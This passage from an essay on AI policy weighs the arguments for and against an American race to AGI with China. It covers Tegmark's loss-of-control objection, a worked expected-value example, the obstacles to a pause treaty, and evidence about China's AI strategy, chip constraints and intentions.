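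Some people turned the race argument against him, as Leavy (2026) did in the UnHerd article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Others doubted his motives. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the September plan, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company does benefit if all companies agree to hold their current positions. That gives outsiders a reason to want independent enforcement, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

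### The case that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's entente strategy within days of its publication. The institute had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. *The AGI Entente Delusion* argued that the strategy was against American security interests, regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. Tegmark reasoned that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it, whether or not that country was a democracy.

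A calculation with invented numbers shows where he and Amodei disagree. Suppose a democratic victory is worth 1, an autocratic victory 0.2 and a loss of control 0, and that racing raises the chance that a democracy finishes first from 50 to 90 percent. If people keep control, the expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.92. Racing is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of keeping control by less than about 35 percent. Someone who thinks a hurried project has almost no chance of keeping control should refuse to race, however much they dislike the Chinese government.

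Tegmark argued that each government had a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building systems they could not control, so his case did not rely on trust between governments. He added that countries could still compete over AI tools that stayed under human control. Amodei answers that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In January he wrote that he could see no way to make authoritarian countries stop. Tegmark has since described a growing split in the safety community, in which one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own side to reach it first, and safely.

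Lifland's position is between the two. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would have it resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He therefore agrees that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one.

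Any deal to pause AI development would be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Aschenbrenner thought such a treaty would collapse because a few months of secret work could bring victory.

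American efforts to widen the lead may also make China less willing to cooperate. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony". The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while restricting its chips and openly trying to increase the American lead. These complaints are predictable from a rival, but they point to a real difficulty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept permanent second place and that the United States should threaten restrictions to get a mutual agreement. On that view, chip controls are most useful as something to trade away, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them whatever China does.

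*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* raises a different objection, that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country dangerous abroad. On this view, Americans should ask whether China is aggressive. The distinction is useful, but regime type has some bearing on war, since democracies have rarely fought one another. Aschenbrenner did offer evidence about China's conduct abroad, including its threats to Taiwan. Repression also matters because of the people it harms, but that alone would not show that the United States needs a military advantage.

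Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could cause harm even if nobody was racing, later went further, calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might make itself true. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America gave Transformer an example from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration had published its plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety rules, though that is only one person's account. There has also been some cooperation, and Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents in September 2026.

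### Whether China is trying to build AGI

The argument that the race is a fiction depends on what China is doing. Transformer based much of its evidence on a forthcoming paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims mainly to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

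Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer argues that their spending does not match their words, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is one of China's smaller contenders. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion RMB, or more than $50 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies were still spending far more, putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres.

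Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan, told Transformer that most Chinese discussion lacked the American story of a single laboratory crossing a frontier into a new era.

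This is good evidence that the Chinese government was not publicly committed to a crash programme. It is weaker evidence about secret work, and little evidence of what China will do later. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had predicted such a delay, writing that the party would "wake up" to AGI once its economic and military value became obvious. His prediction is hard to test, because Chinese inaction fits it as well as action does. Still, Chinese leaders had reacted quickly to an earlier foreign success, AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

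Anthropic replied that China was the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and that its army was already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of drones. It attributed China's position to a lack of chips. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories had said that a shortage of computing power was holding them back, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". A laboratory might spend less than OpenAI because it cannot buy enough chips or because it doesn't want to build AGI, so the gap in investment is weak evidence of China's intentions. Lifting the export controls might reveal more, but anyone who believes that a lead in AI could be decisive would consider that test far too dangerous.

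Anthropic also argued that China could gain an advantage without the best models by using cheaper ones in its economy and security services. If that is the main danger, an American lead in models would not remove it, and the case for that lead could no longer rest on the premise that the prospect of AGI had added.
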